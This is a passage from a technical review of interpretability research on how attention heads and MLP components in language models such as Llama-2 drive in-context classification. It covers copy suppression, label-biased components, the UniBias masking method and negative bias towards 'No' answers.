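They then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head. Disabling the TR heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell sharply too. Disabling the TL heads lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the share of valid answers fell by only about 10%. The model usually still answered with one of the labels but chose the wrong one more often.

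In two further tests, the researchers also changed the prompt. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which leaves nothing to learn about how texts relate to labels, disabling the TL heads hardly mattered but disabling the TR heads still did. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1", disabling the TR heads mattered much less. Yang and colleagues explain that the prompt no longer used the labels those heads recognise. This is a little surprising because TR heads overlap with induction heads, which should copy "0" as readily as "negative". Many TR heads may respond only to certain words instead of copying whatever they find.

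Disabling the TL heads still hurt accuracy when the labels were arbitrary. A head that attends to "funny" in the new review and makes "positive" a more likely output could rely on what the model learned in training, but nothing in training links "funny" to "1". So some TL heads probably depend on earlier components that extract this link from the demonstrations, even though the heads themselves attend mainly to the new input.

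The researchers also added the outputs of these heads to prompts without demonstrations. The outputs of TR heads restored accuracy to roughly the level that demonstrations give, and those of TL heads helped less. TL heads helped more than TR heads when the task was to write short film reviews with a given sentiment, which has no fixed set of answers. This result is weaker evidence because the task was simple and a language model graded the reviews.

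Component accuracy can't detect task recognition. Chang and colleagues compare only the logits of the label words, so raising all of them equally doesn't change a component's prediction. A head could therefore score 50% on a two-label task even if the model needs it to answer with a label at all. Good components should be more like TL heads, because in a two-label task a component is correct exactly when the numerator of the TL fraction is positive. Neither study reports how much good components and TL heads overlap.

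### Why accuracy far below chance is informative

In Chang and colleagues' study, the worst component of Llama-2-13B scores 8.2% on SST-2, about 37 standard errors below chance. To be wrong on 92% of reviews, it must in effect distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. Multiplying its contribution by −1 reverses its margin on every example and raises its accuracy to 91.8%. A component with no information about the label would score about 50% both before and after this reversal.

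The worst components contain about as much information as the best. On all five two-label tasks, reversing the predictions of Llama-3-8B's worst component brings its accuracy within 1.3 points of the best component's. On RTE, for example, the best component scores 76.3% and the worst scores 23.4%, or 76.6% when reversed. The gap is at most 1.4 points for Mistral-Instruct-7B but reaches 5.3 points for Llama-2-13B. A plausible explanation is that the best and worst components read the same evidence from the residual stream and write it back with opposite signs.

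An accuracy below chance is less informative when there are more labels. Llama-2-7B's worst component on AGNews chooses the right topic for 3% of stories, so its top choice is almost certainly wrong. Guessing among the other three topics would be right about 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. Reversing the sign of the component's logits selects the topic with the lowest logit, which may also be wrong. For example, if a component's logits for World, Sports, Business and Technology are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the story is about business, the component wrongly chooses World before the reversal and Technology after it.

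Whether reversing a component works with four labels depends on what the component does. Suppose a head attends most to the right label and lowers each label's logit in proportion to its attention. The right label would then get the lowest logit, so reversing the head would work. A component that is wrong for some other reason might still be wrong after being reversed.

### Three heads that lower the right label

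Chang and colleagues found three Llama-2-7B heads that attend mostly to the correct label on SST-2 but lower its logit: L19H15 (head 15 in layer 19), L15H14 and L18H9. These heads behave like the head with a negative $c$ in the formula above. All three attend most to the four labels in the demonstrations.

The more these heads attend to "positive", the more they lower its logit. The correlation is −0.97 for L19H15, −0.96 for L15H14 and −0.89 for L18H9, so attention to the label accounts for 94%, 92% and 79% of the variation in what the heads add to its logit (the squared correlations). By Yang and colleagues' measure, such heads might count as task-recognition heads, because they attend to the labels and write strongly in the label directions.

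The correlations are strong, but they don't explain why the heads attend more to the correct label. The heads might match the new review with similar demonstrations, or they might respond to a prediction that earlier layers have already made. In the second case, they should attend more to whichever label the earlier layers predict, even when it is wrong. Changing the earlier layers' prediction and measuring the heads' attention would distinguish the two explanations, but Chang and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

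The pattern doesn't extend to the other tasks, where the worst heads usually attend to a question mark, a newline or the special token that starts every text. Chang and colleagues don't explain these heads' behaviour. A question mark or newline may hold information that earlier layers moved there from the preceding text, but the start token can't, because each position in these models receives information only from earlier positions and the start token has none. Its vectors are therefore the same for every prompt, so a head that put all its attention there would give the same answer every time and score exactly at chance. If a head that attends mostly to the start token scores far below chance, the variation in its output must come from how much attention it gives to other tokens and what information it takes from them.

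### Negative heads and copy suppression

Researchers found heads that make the right answer less likely before anyone measured component accuracy. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In 99.3% of such sentences, the model gives the right name (here "Mary") a higher probability than the repeated name (here "John"). Heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower their logits.

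To check that this wasn't specific to their sentences, Wang and colleagues took the model's early representation of a name and computed what each head would output if it attended only to that name. For the name movers, the name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits more than 95% of the time. The negative name movers lower the name's logit instead. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of these heads' output, the name was in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

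McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that L10H7 does this to most words in ordinary web text. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. L10H7 attends back to the "love" already in the text and lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war". They call this behaviour copy suppression, and it explains the negative name movers. In the sentence about the shop, the name movers have already predicted "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so L10H7 lowers its logit. The head does this whether the copied word is right or wrong.

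Part of their evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall most. The researchers also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. This changed the model's output probabilities by only 23.1% as much as replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, so they say that copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does. The figure falls to 45% if they measure the absolute change in the model's loss instead.

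The three SST-2 heads resemble L10H7, but nobody has shown that they do the same thing. Chang and colleagues didn't check whether earlier layers already predict the label, which copy suppression requires. If the heads do suppress copying, in-context classification suits them very poorly, because the demonstrations here cover every label. The correct answer therefore always appears earlier in the prompt, and a head that lowers the logits of copied words will tend to lower the correct answer's logit too.

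### Why would a model have such heads?

Training rewards a model for predicting text in general, and a head that is harmful on one kind of prompt can still help on average. McDougall and colleagues found that head L10H7 worsened predictions on web text almost as often as it improved them, but its average effect was still beneficial.

Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads let a model hedge. During training, the loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 98% and a rival the remaining 2%. Raising the first to 99% lowers the loss by 0.01 if that token is right, but raises it by 0.69 if the rival is right. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the first token is right more than about 98.6% of the time. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 reduces GPT-2 Small's overconfidence,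 while most heads increase it.

That could be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues also suggest that negative heads correct early heads, which learn to copy words too readily because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. A third idea is that negative heads compensate for GPT-2's use of one matrix for both reading and writing tokens, which pushes the model to repeat the current token. But Pythia, a family of models with separate matrices, also shows copy suppression, though more weakly, so this can't be the whole explanation.

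*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested the copying idea by checking which behaviour develops first, using saved checkpoints of three Pythia models and the same kind of sentence about two names. Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name, "John". The 160-million-parameter model was right only 31.7% of the time at step 2,000 of 143,000. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their outputs with averages from other prompts weakened the model's preference for it. The head that later suppresses "John" gave his second mention less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000, but 85% by step 3,000.

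They then put the finished version of that one head into the early model and left the rest unchanged. Accuracy rose to 68.7%, and the average preference between the names moved 35% of the way to its final value. In the two larger models, it moved 68% of the way (410 million parameters) and 41% of the way (1 billion parameters).

This order fits the idea that suppression corrects excessive copying, but Dahiya and Blondin don't claim to explain why copying comes first, and the order could also reflect the training data. Whether a suppressing head looks good or bad depends on which word it suppresses. Dahiya and Blondin's head improves the model's accuracy because it lowers the score of the wrong name, while L10H7 in GPT-2 Small counts as harmful on almost identical sentences because it lowers the score of the right one.

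Other work suggests that suppression has more than one use. In a small transformer trained to sort lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found a copy-suppressing head that works in parallel with the copying head. It doesn't receive the copying head's output, so it can't be responding to that head's errors, and the paper concludes that it makes small adjustments to the result. Suppression can also prevent repetition when a model has to list several answers, such as the cities of a country. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that attention and MLP layers lower the logits of answers already given, while MLP layers also raise the logits of new answers. Most of the heads it examined did some copying and some suppressing, so a strict division into two types would be too simple.

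Researchers also disagree about how selective suppression is. Some had concluded that certain heads help a model give factual answers by suppressing false statements in the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) suggests that these heads have only a limited ability to single out false statements, and considers whether they suppress copying in general, which would affect true statements in the prompt as well.

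### Opposite instructions

If a component's sign matters more than its information, changing the question should turn bad components into good ones. Chang and colleagues tested this on Mistral-Instruct-7B with two tasks that use different short stories. Each story has a beginning, an ending and two possible middles. One task asks which middle makes the story plausible, and the other asks which makes it implausible. The model answers "1" or "2".

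The full model was right 76.8% of the time when asked for the plausible middle and 40.6% when asked for the implausible one. Components that did well on one task tended to do badly on the other (average correlation −0.60). Many components seem to respond to plausibility the same way whatever the instruction. The component with the lowest accuracy at choosing the plausible middle scored 58.7% at choosing the implausible one, 18.1 points more than the full model.

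Chang and colleagues conclude that the model can do the second task but misunderstands the negation. The correlation supports this, but the 18-point gain is less impressive than it seems, because reversing the full model's answers would give 59.4%, slightly better than the chosen component. Both figures are well below the 76.8% that the model gets on the first task. If the model ignored the negation, and the stories were equally difficult, it would choose the plausible middle 76.8% of the time and score about 23%. It scores 40.6%, which suggests that the negation has some effect, but not enough to reverse most of its answers.

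*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) looked for heads that respond to negation in Gemma 3, a model family from 2025. It used pairs of questions, one with a negation and one without, on which the 12-billion-parameter version succeeded. It then ran the negated question with five selected heads restored to the outputs they had on the original question. This shifted a normalised measure of the gap between the two answers by 21.4%, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of five heads from the same layers. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the shifts were 29.5% and 12.0%.

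For L31H13, one of the five heads in the larger model, restoring only what it took from the answer tokens made the original answer more likely. So under negation, this head reads the answers in the prompt and lowers the probability of the one that is no longer right. Mistral-Instruct-7B may lack heads like this, or they may be too weak to outweigh the components that favour the plausible middle.

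## Why do some components always predict the same label?

A component predicts the same label for every example when its direct contribution always gives that label the highest logit. Some components favour a particular label word whatever the prompt contains. Others attend to a fixed place in the prompt, such as the last demonstration or the first answer option, and raise the logit of the label there. Some may do almost nothing on the task, so a tiny constant preference determines their prediction.

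### How common they are

Chang and colleagues count a component as label-biased only if it predicts one label on all 2,000 test examples. A component that answers "positive" 1,999 times and "negative" once doesn't qualify. Even so, the average share of label-biased components is 29.1% in Llama-2-7B, or about 307 of its 1,056 components. These are the shares for each task, in per cent, averaged over 15 prompts:

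| Task | Labels | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-Instruct-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 31.9 | 38.3 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 18.9 | 18.7 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| QQP | 2 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 32.3 | 42.4 |
| WiC | 2 | 44.2 | 39.3 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| RTE | 2 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 27.6 | 36.9 |
| MNLI | 3 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| AGNews | 4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 14.5 | 15.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 11.5 | 13.1 | 8.4 | 15.0 |
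| Average | | 29.1 | 26.4 | 22.8 | 29.7 |

The share of components that always predict the same label is low on the tasks with four labels, probably because one label has to outscore three others on every example. The number of labels can't be the only factor, since BoolQ has two labels and much lower shares than the other two-label tasks. In Llama-2-7B, the shares are highest on WiC and QQP, where the full model is also weak. If a component picks up little about a task, its margin between the labels hardly varies, so a small preference for one label is enough to make it predict that label every time. But this doesn't explain SST-2 well, where the share is also high even though the best component scores 91.7%.

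The share of components that count as label-biased also depends on the size of the test set. If a component's margins follow a normal distribution with an average about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, there is a 50% chance that all its margins on 2,000 examples have the same sign. With 100 examples, an average about 2.5 standard deviations from zero gives the same chance, so more components would count as label-biased.

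Attention weights always sum to one, so when no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, often to the start token. If a head that attends only to the start token always adds 0.001 more to "negative" than to "positive", it is label-biased but makes no practical difference, because the definition, like accuracy, ignores the size of the margin.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B, and found this pattern in heads that copy labels from the demonstrations. When no label appeared twice in the prompt, these heads attended to the start of the prompt and favoured no label. Some of Chang and colleagues' label-biased components could be idle in the same way, but it isn't known how many.

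### A constant prediction can hide information

Suppose a component's margin averages +3 on positive reviews and +2 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group. It predicts "positive" for every review and scores 50%, but its margins still separate the two groups. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.5 would raise its accuracy to about 95%. In a random pair of one positive and one negative review, the positive one would have the higher margin 99% of the time.

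So a label-biased component can carry as much information as a good one. The share of such pairs that a component ranks correctly would show which components are informative, but Chang and colleagues don't report it. Nobody knows how many of the 307 components in Llama-2-7B would become good classifiers with a different cut-off.

Whole models can also keep predicting the same label. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Some of them collapse to a single label, even though information about the demonstrations and the new input can still be read from their internal states. Whether a model collapses depends on the label words. When a pair of label words has a strong bias, rearranging the demonstrations doesn't change which label the model predicts.

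*In-Context Fixation* (2026) describes a similar effect in few-shot classification, where the labels shown in the demonstrations can override the meaning of the text. The model's middle layers encode the correct answer, and the upper layers then overwrite it. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have computed the right one.

### Demonstrations with only one label

A component that always predicts "negative" may be copying something from the demonstrations. Chang and colleagues tested this on the two most biased components in a two-label task, one for each label. They kept the template fixed, used prompts with balanced labels, four negative demonstrations or four positive ones, and drew five sets of demonstrations for each kind of prompt. Both components gave their usual label to every test example with every set, so the one that favoured "negative" did so even when all the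 demonstrations were positive.

This rules out copying, since a head that copied labels would have switched to "positive" when it was the only label in the demonstrations. It also rules out the opposite, since a head that lowered the logits of labels in the demonstrations would have predicted "negative" after four positive demonstrations and "positive" after four negative ones.

The test does not rule out that the bias comes from the wording of the prompt. One of the SST-2 templates asks whether the review is "positive or negative", and a head that always attended to the option named last would favour "negative" regardless of the demonstrations. Swapping the two words in the question would test this. The two components are also the most extreme of their kind, so they are the least likely to change. Components with smaller average margins might well respond to the demonstrations.

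### Label words that MLP layers favour

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for the internal sources of label bias in Llama-2-7B. They split MLP layers into smaller units than Chang and colleagues did. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each of its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

The value vector $v_i$ is a row of the layer's second weight matrix, so it is the same for every input, and only its coefficient $m_i$ varies. If $v_i$ points more towards "positive" than "negative", it favours "positive" whenever $m_i$ is above zero.

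Zhou and colleagues multiplied every value vector by the output matrix and kept those for which a label word was among the top ten tokens in the vocabulary. They then added up the logits for each label word, without running the model on any text. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and the model also predicted "positive" more often on SST-2 when the prompt had no demonstrations. Both gaps were wider when the labels were "good" and "bad", and reversed when they were "satisfied" and "disappointed".

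This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only three pairs of words, and the totals leave out the coefficients. A vector with a large logit for "good" barely affects predictions on film reviews if its coefficient there is always close to zero.

### A head that follows the last demonstration

Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat the most recent label. Zhou and colleagues compared two heads in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B on 40 film reviews, using prompts with one positive and one negative demonstration. They measured each head's attention to the two label words.

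Head L16H29 attended much more to the last label, whether or not it was correct. When the researchers reversed the order of the demonstrations, the head still attended to the last label, and its logits favoured that label.

Head L16H19 gave the two labels almost equal attention on average, but it usually gave more to the label that matched the review. If we treat the label with more attention as the head's answer, it classifies 35 of the 40 reviews correctly. With so few reviews, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 74% to 95%. This score is based on attention, so it doesn't establish that the head raises the correct label's logit.

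L16H29 has no fixed preference for either word, but it can still be label-biased by Chang and colleagues' definition. They test each prompt on all 2,000 examples without changing its demonstrations, so a head that always copies the last demonstration's label gives the same answer every time. The shares in the table therefore probably include heads that copy the label at a particular position as well as components that favour a word. The two components in the one-label test can't be copying the last demonstration's label, because their predictions stayed the same when that label changed.

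### Letters and positions in multiple-choice questions

On multiple-choice questions, a model that tends to answer "A" could be biased towards the letter or towards the first position. Zhou and colleagues found both biases in Llama-2-7B, using 48 school science questions from ARC. The MLP value vectors were biased towards the letter "A". One attention head was biased towards whichever option came first, even after the researchers changed the order. Since "A" is usually the first option, the two biases normally add up.

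Other models favour different labels. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates the effects of letter and position by relabelling the options D, C, B, A. On hard questions, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as expected, regardless of its position. Another model preferred "C" in the usual order but "D" when that letter came first, so both letter and position mattered. On easy questions, the models' choices were fairly balanced. A constant offset would produce this pattern because it can change the answer only when the evidence for the right option is weak.

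*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoid "D" rather than prefer "A". Its design can't separate the effect of the letter from that of its position. Neither of these studies examines the models' internal components to find which ones are responsible.

*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* selected attention heads that attend strongly to the option symbols on one dataset and examined the same heads on another. On both datasets, the model was more accurate with symbol sets for which these heads concentrated more clearly on one option. The choice of symbols may therefore affect how well these heads can select an answer, but the evidence is only a correlation.

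### How UniBias identifies biased components

Zhou and colleagues' UniBias method looks for value vectors and heads whose output is related to the labels, favours some labels over others, and varies little from one example to the next.

For a head, let $a_j^{(k)}$ be the logit it gives label $j$ on example $k$, with $c$ labels and $p$ examples. The criteria are

$$\text{Relatedness:} \quad \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} a_j^{(k)} > t_1$$

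$$\text{Bias:} \quad \frac{1}{pc}\sum_{k}\sum_{j} \left(a_j^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}\right) > t_2$$

$$\text{Low variance:} \quad \sum_{j} w_j \frac{\sigma_j}{\bar{a}_j} < t_3$$

Here $\mu^{(k)}$ is the average of the label logits on example $k$, and $\bar{a}_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of label $j$'s logit across the examples. The weight $w_j$ is meant to be label $j$'s share of the total mean logit, $\bar{a}_j / \sum_i \bar{a}_i$. With that weight, the third expression simplifies to $\sum_j \sigma_j / \sum_j \bar{a}_j$.

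The bias formula can't be right as printed. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero. If the logits are 4 and 2, their mean is 3, and the deviations are +1 and −1. Every component would therefore get a bias of exactly zero. The final conference version by Zhou and colleagues has the same formula. Their description in words refers to how far each label's average logit lies from the overall average, so the intended measure is probably

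$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_{j} \left|\bar{a}_j - \bar{a}\right|$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average over all labels and examples. Squaring the deviations would also work. Averaging over the examples has to come before taking absolute values. Otherwise a head that strongly favoured the right label every time would get a high bias score.

A value vector is fixed, so its label logits are the same on every example. The third criterion therefore uses the standard deviation of the vector's coefficient divided by the coefficient's mean.

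The table uses four invented heads to illustrate which heads the criteria select. It lists each head's logits for "positive" and "negative", in that order, on one positive and one negative review, and uses the corrected bias measure.

| Head | Logits on the positive review | Logits on the negative review | Relatedness | Bias | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 |
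| C | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| D | 10.5, 9 | 9.5, 9 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Suppose the thresholds are a relatedness above 3, a bias above 0.4 and a variation below 0.1. Head A meets all three, and head B, which classifies both reviews correctly, doesn't. Head C always predicts "positive", by a larger margin than head A, but its relatedness is too low because its logit for one label is negative. Head D meets all three criteria even though it contains useful information, as its margin is larger on the positive review (1.5) than on the negative one (0.5). Its variation comes out small because the formula divides by the size of the logits, which are high for both labels.

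So the components that UniBias selects aren't the same as Chang and colleagues' label-biased components. Another difference is that the printed formula for a head's logits leaves out the final normalisation, whose learned multipliers can change which label scores highest.

### Choosing the thresholds and masking

UniBias chooses the thresholds by grid search, trying every combination of candidate values. For each combination, it removes the selected components and measures the model's average logit for each label on a small support set, normally 20 training examples per label. It keeps the combination that brings these averages closest to equal. Many combinations select the same components. On SST-2, a search over 80 combinations for the value vectors produced only four different sets of vectors.

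The search uses the labels only to balance the classes. Zhou and colleagues got similar results with about 40 unlabelled examples per class. Results levelled off at about 20 labelled examples per class.

UniBias masks a head by setting its output to zero, and a value vector by setting its coefficient to zero. The rest of the MLP layer stays in place. The masking happens while the model runs, so it also affects later components.

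### Results on 12 datasets

Zhou and colleagues tested the method with one demonstration per label and repeated each experiment with five sets of demonstrations. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. For Llama-2-7B, it also shows the effect of masking only value vectors or only heads.

| Dataset | 7B: unaltered | 7B: vectors masked | 7B: heads masked | 7B: both masked | 13B: unaltered | 13B: both masked |
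|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.5 |
| MR (film reviews) | 89.4 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 90.1 | 92.2 |
| CR (product reviews) | 91.5 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five labels) | 47.0 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| AGNews | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| TREC (type of question, six labels) | 72.9 | 73.0 | 80.7 | 80.8 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
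| MNLI | 53.8 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 62.4 | 64.7 |
| RTE | 66.2 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 67.7 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| WiC | 50.0 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 67.6 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 83.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7 | 42.6 | 44.7 | 44.8 | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| Average | 67.1 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 75.5 |

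UniBias improves Llama-2-7B on all 12 datasets and Llama-2-13B on 11 of them. On average, it also beats the best of three calibration methods, by 1.76 points on the 7B model and 2.45 on the 13B model.

The gains vary a lot between tasks. On Llama-2-7B, SST-2, SST-5 and TREC account for more than half of the total gain. On Llama-2-13B, COPA alone accounts for 44%, and without it the average gain falls from 3.0 points to 1.8. The COPA test set has only 100 questions, and the unaltered model's accuracy on it has a standard deviation of 10.4 points across the five sets of demonstrations.

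On Llama-2-7B, masking heads gives an average gain of 2.6 points, compared with 1.3 for masking value vectors. On TREC and SST-5, nearly all of the improvement comes from masking the heads. On SST-2, masking either kind helps almost as much as masking both, probably because both kinds push the model towards the same label, so masking one roughly balances the labels and leaves little for the other mask to correct.

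The method also makes accuracy less dependent on the prompt. On SST-2, the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations falls from 6.0 points to 0.6. When Zhou and colleagues changed the choice of demonstrations, their order or the template, the accuracy of Llama-2-7B varied by 8 to 26 points without UniBias and by less than 4 points with it. On RTE, however, the standard deviation across sets of demonstrations fell only from 7.3 points to 6.4.

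The method often selects the same heads for different tasks. Zhou and colleagues masked eight of these heads without running a new search for each task. Across six datasets, this raised average accuracy from 70.8% to 74.0%, compared with 74.8% for the full method. Masking less than 1% of the model's 1,024 heads therefore produced most of the improvement. It's unclear how well this would work on new tasks, because Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they used the same six datasets to select the heads.

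These results show that masking the selected components helps, but not that the three criteria find the right ones. The search keeps whichever mask best balances the labels, and balancing the labels can raise accuracy by itself. Running the same search over random groups of components would help test this, but the paper reports no such control. The models are also old, though *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) still includes the method among its baselines for multiple-choice questions.

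### Heads that attend to "No"

A fixed preference for "No" can make a model reject correct answers in yes/no questions. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024) turned reasoning problems into questions such as "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" and tested GPT-4 and four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models were usually right when they answered "Yes", but they rejected many correct answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the open models, also tended to be more confident in its "No" answers.

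The instruction in these prompts tells the model to answer "Yes" or "No". To find heads that attend more to "No", Yu and colleagues defined a negative attention score:

$$\text{NAS} = \sum_{i} \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right) \log\left(\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}\right)$$

The sum covers the tokens after the instruction, and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to the word "No" in the instruction. The first factor grows with the total attention to the two options, and the logarithm is positive if "No" gets more attention than "Yes". A token that gives 0.3 of its attention to "No" and 0.1 to "Yes" adds $0.4 \times \log 3 \approx 0.44$ to the sum, and a token with those weights swapped adds −0.44.

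Yu and colleagues summed the score over all heads and compared it with the model's confidence in "No" on 1,500 questions. The correlation ranged from 0.36 for Mistral to 0.63 for Gemma, so the summed score accounts for 13% to 40% of the variation in confidence.

They also selected the 100 highest-scoring heads separately for general knowledge, mathematics and logic, keeping only heads that scored highly on at least 90% of the questions in a domain. Between 74% and 80% of the heads were the same across domains, whereas two random sets of 100 heads in Llama-3-8B would share only about 10%. These heads therefore seem to favour "No" whatever the question is about.

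The score has two weaknesses as a measure of label bias. A head can attend to a word and lower that word's logit, as the three bad heads on SST-2 do. The instruction also names "Yes" first and "No" second, so a head that always attends more to the later option would get a high score. The correlation with confidence suggests that attention to "No" raises its logit overall, but it doesn't show what any particular head does.

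Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the high-scoring heads, one at a time, on questions whose correct answer was "Yes". They report that this narrowed the gap between the two kinds of error without lowering general reasoning performance. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same score to compare prompting techniques. It suggests that giving the model more text to process before it answers can reduce or increase the preference for "No", depending on where the added text directs attention.

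### Does a biased head cause the model's bias?

A head with a constant preference doesn't necessarily cause the full model's preference. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) reports a relevant result from research on social bias, a different subject with similar methods. Changing the prompt moved its measure of unfairness by 0.787, while masking the heads identified as biased moved it by 0.000 (95% confidence interval ±0.063). The selection of heads was also unstable. Another way of reading the heads' outputs selected sets that shared only two or three of ten heads with the original sets.

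*In-Context Fixation* finds heads that promote the labels shown in the demonstrations. These heads are sufficient to cause this effect, but it persists without them, which suggests that many other components contribute. *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* looks for directions in the model's internal states that correspond to the bias, instead of choosing components. It finds these directions using examples that follow a simple rule, such as "the first option is correct". Correcting for them made the accuracy of instruction-tuned models vary less between prompts.

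A head may also look biased because it corrects a bias elsewhere. Gao and Gao found about two dozen heads that lower the logit of the most recent label. In a two-label task, such a head favours the other label, so it could easily count as label-biased on a fixed prompt. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages nearly tripled the model's margin in favour of the correct label, but it also biased the model towards the most recent label, a bias the heads had been counteracting.

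Removing every component that always favors the same label could therefore make a model more biased. UniBias partly guards against this because its search scores each mask by how balanced the full model's label logits are. Its relatedness criterion also tends to exclude heads that lower the label logits.

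## Do components behave the same across prompts, datasets and training?

Component accuracies change little when the demonstrations change, but a lot when the template does. On Llama-2-7B, they correlate at 0.80 on average between different sets of demonstrations and at only 0.34 between unrelated templates. The best component on one dataset usually does well on a related one, though in the strongest model it is usually less accurate than the full model on the related dataset. Good components appear early in training, but the one that ends up best isn't the best from the start.

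### Two measures of agreement

Chang and colleagues score every component of Llama-2-7B under two prompts and compare the resulting lists of 1,056 accuracies in two ways. The first is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the two accuracies rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A uniform change doesn't affect it, so if every component lost 10 points under the second prompt, the correlation would still be 1.

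The second measure looks only at the five best components under each prompt. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of five, their intersection over union (IoU) is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of five components have an IoU of 0.11 if they share one component, 0.25 if they share two, 0.43 if they share three and 0.67 if they share four. Two sets of five drawn at random from 1,056 components would have an average IoU below 0.003, so even a value of 0.1 is far above chance.

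### Demonstrations, small edits and unrelated templates

Chang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts that differ in one of three ways. Some pairs share a template but use different demonstrations. Others share demonstrations but use two different templates from the three used for each task. The rest consist of the worst of the three templates and a slightly edited version of it, for example with an added space, that raised the full model's average accuracy by at least 10 points.

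These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Correlation: new demonstrations | small edit | unrelated template | IoU: new demonstrations | small edit | unrelated template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| BoolQ | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| QQP | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AGNews | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
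| ARC-Easy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.11 |

The researchers made small edits only for these five tasks, where accuracy varied most between templates. Over all eight tasks, the average correlation for Llama-2-7B is 0.76 between demonstrations and 0.27 between unrelated templates. For the other three models, the averages are 0.79 to 0.86 between demonstrations and 0.36 to 0.44 between unrelated templates.

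The set of top components is less stable than the correlations suggest. On SST-2, component accuracies correlate at 0.81 between sets of demonstrations, but the top five components have an IoU of only 0.36, which means the two sets typically share two or three components. Several components near the top probably have nearly the same accuracy, so a small change is enough to reorder them.

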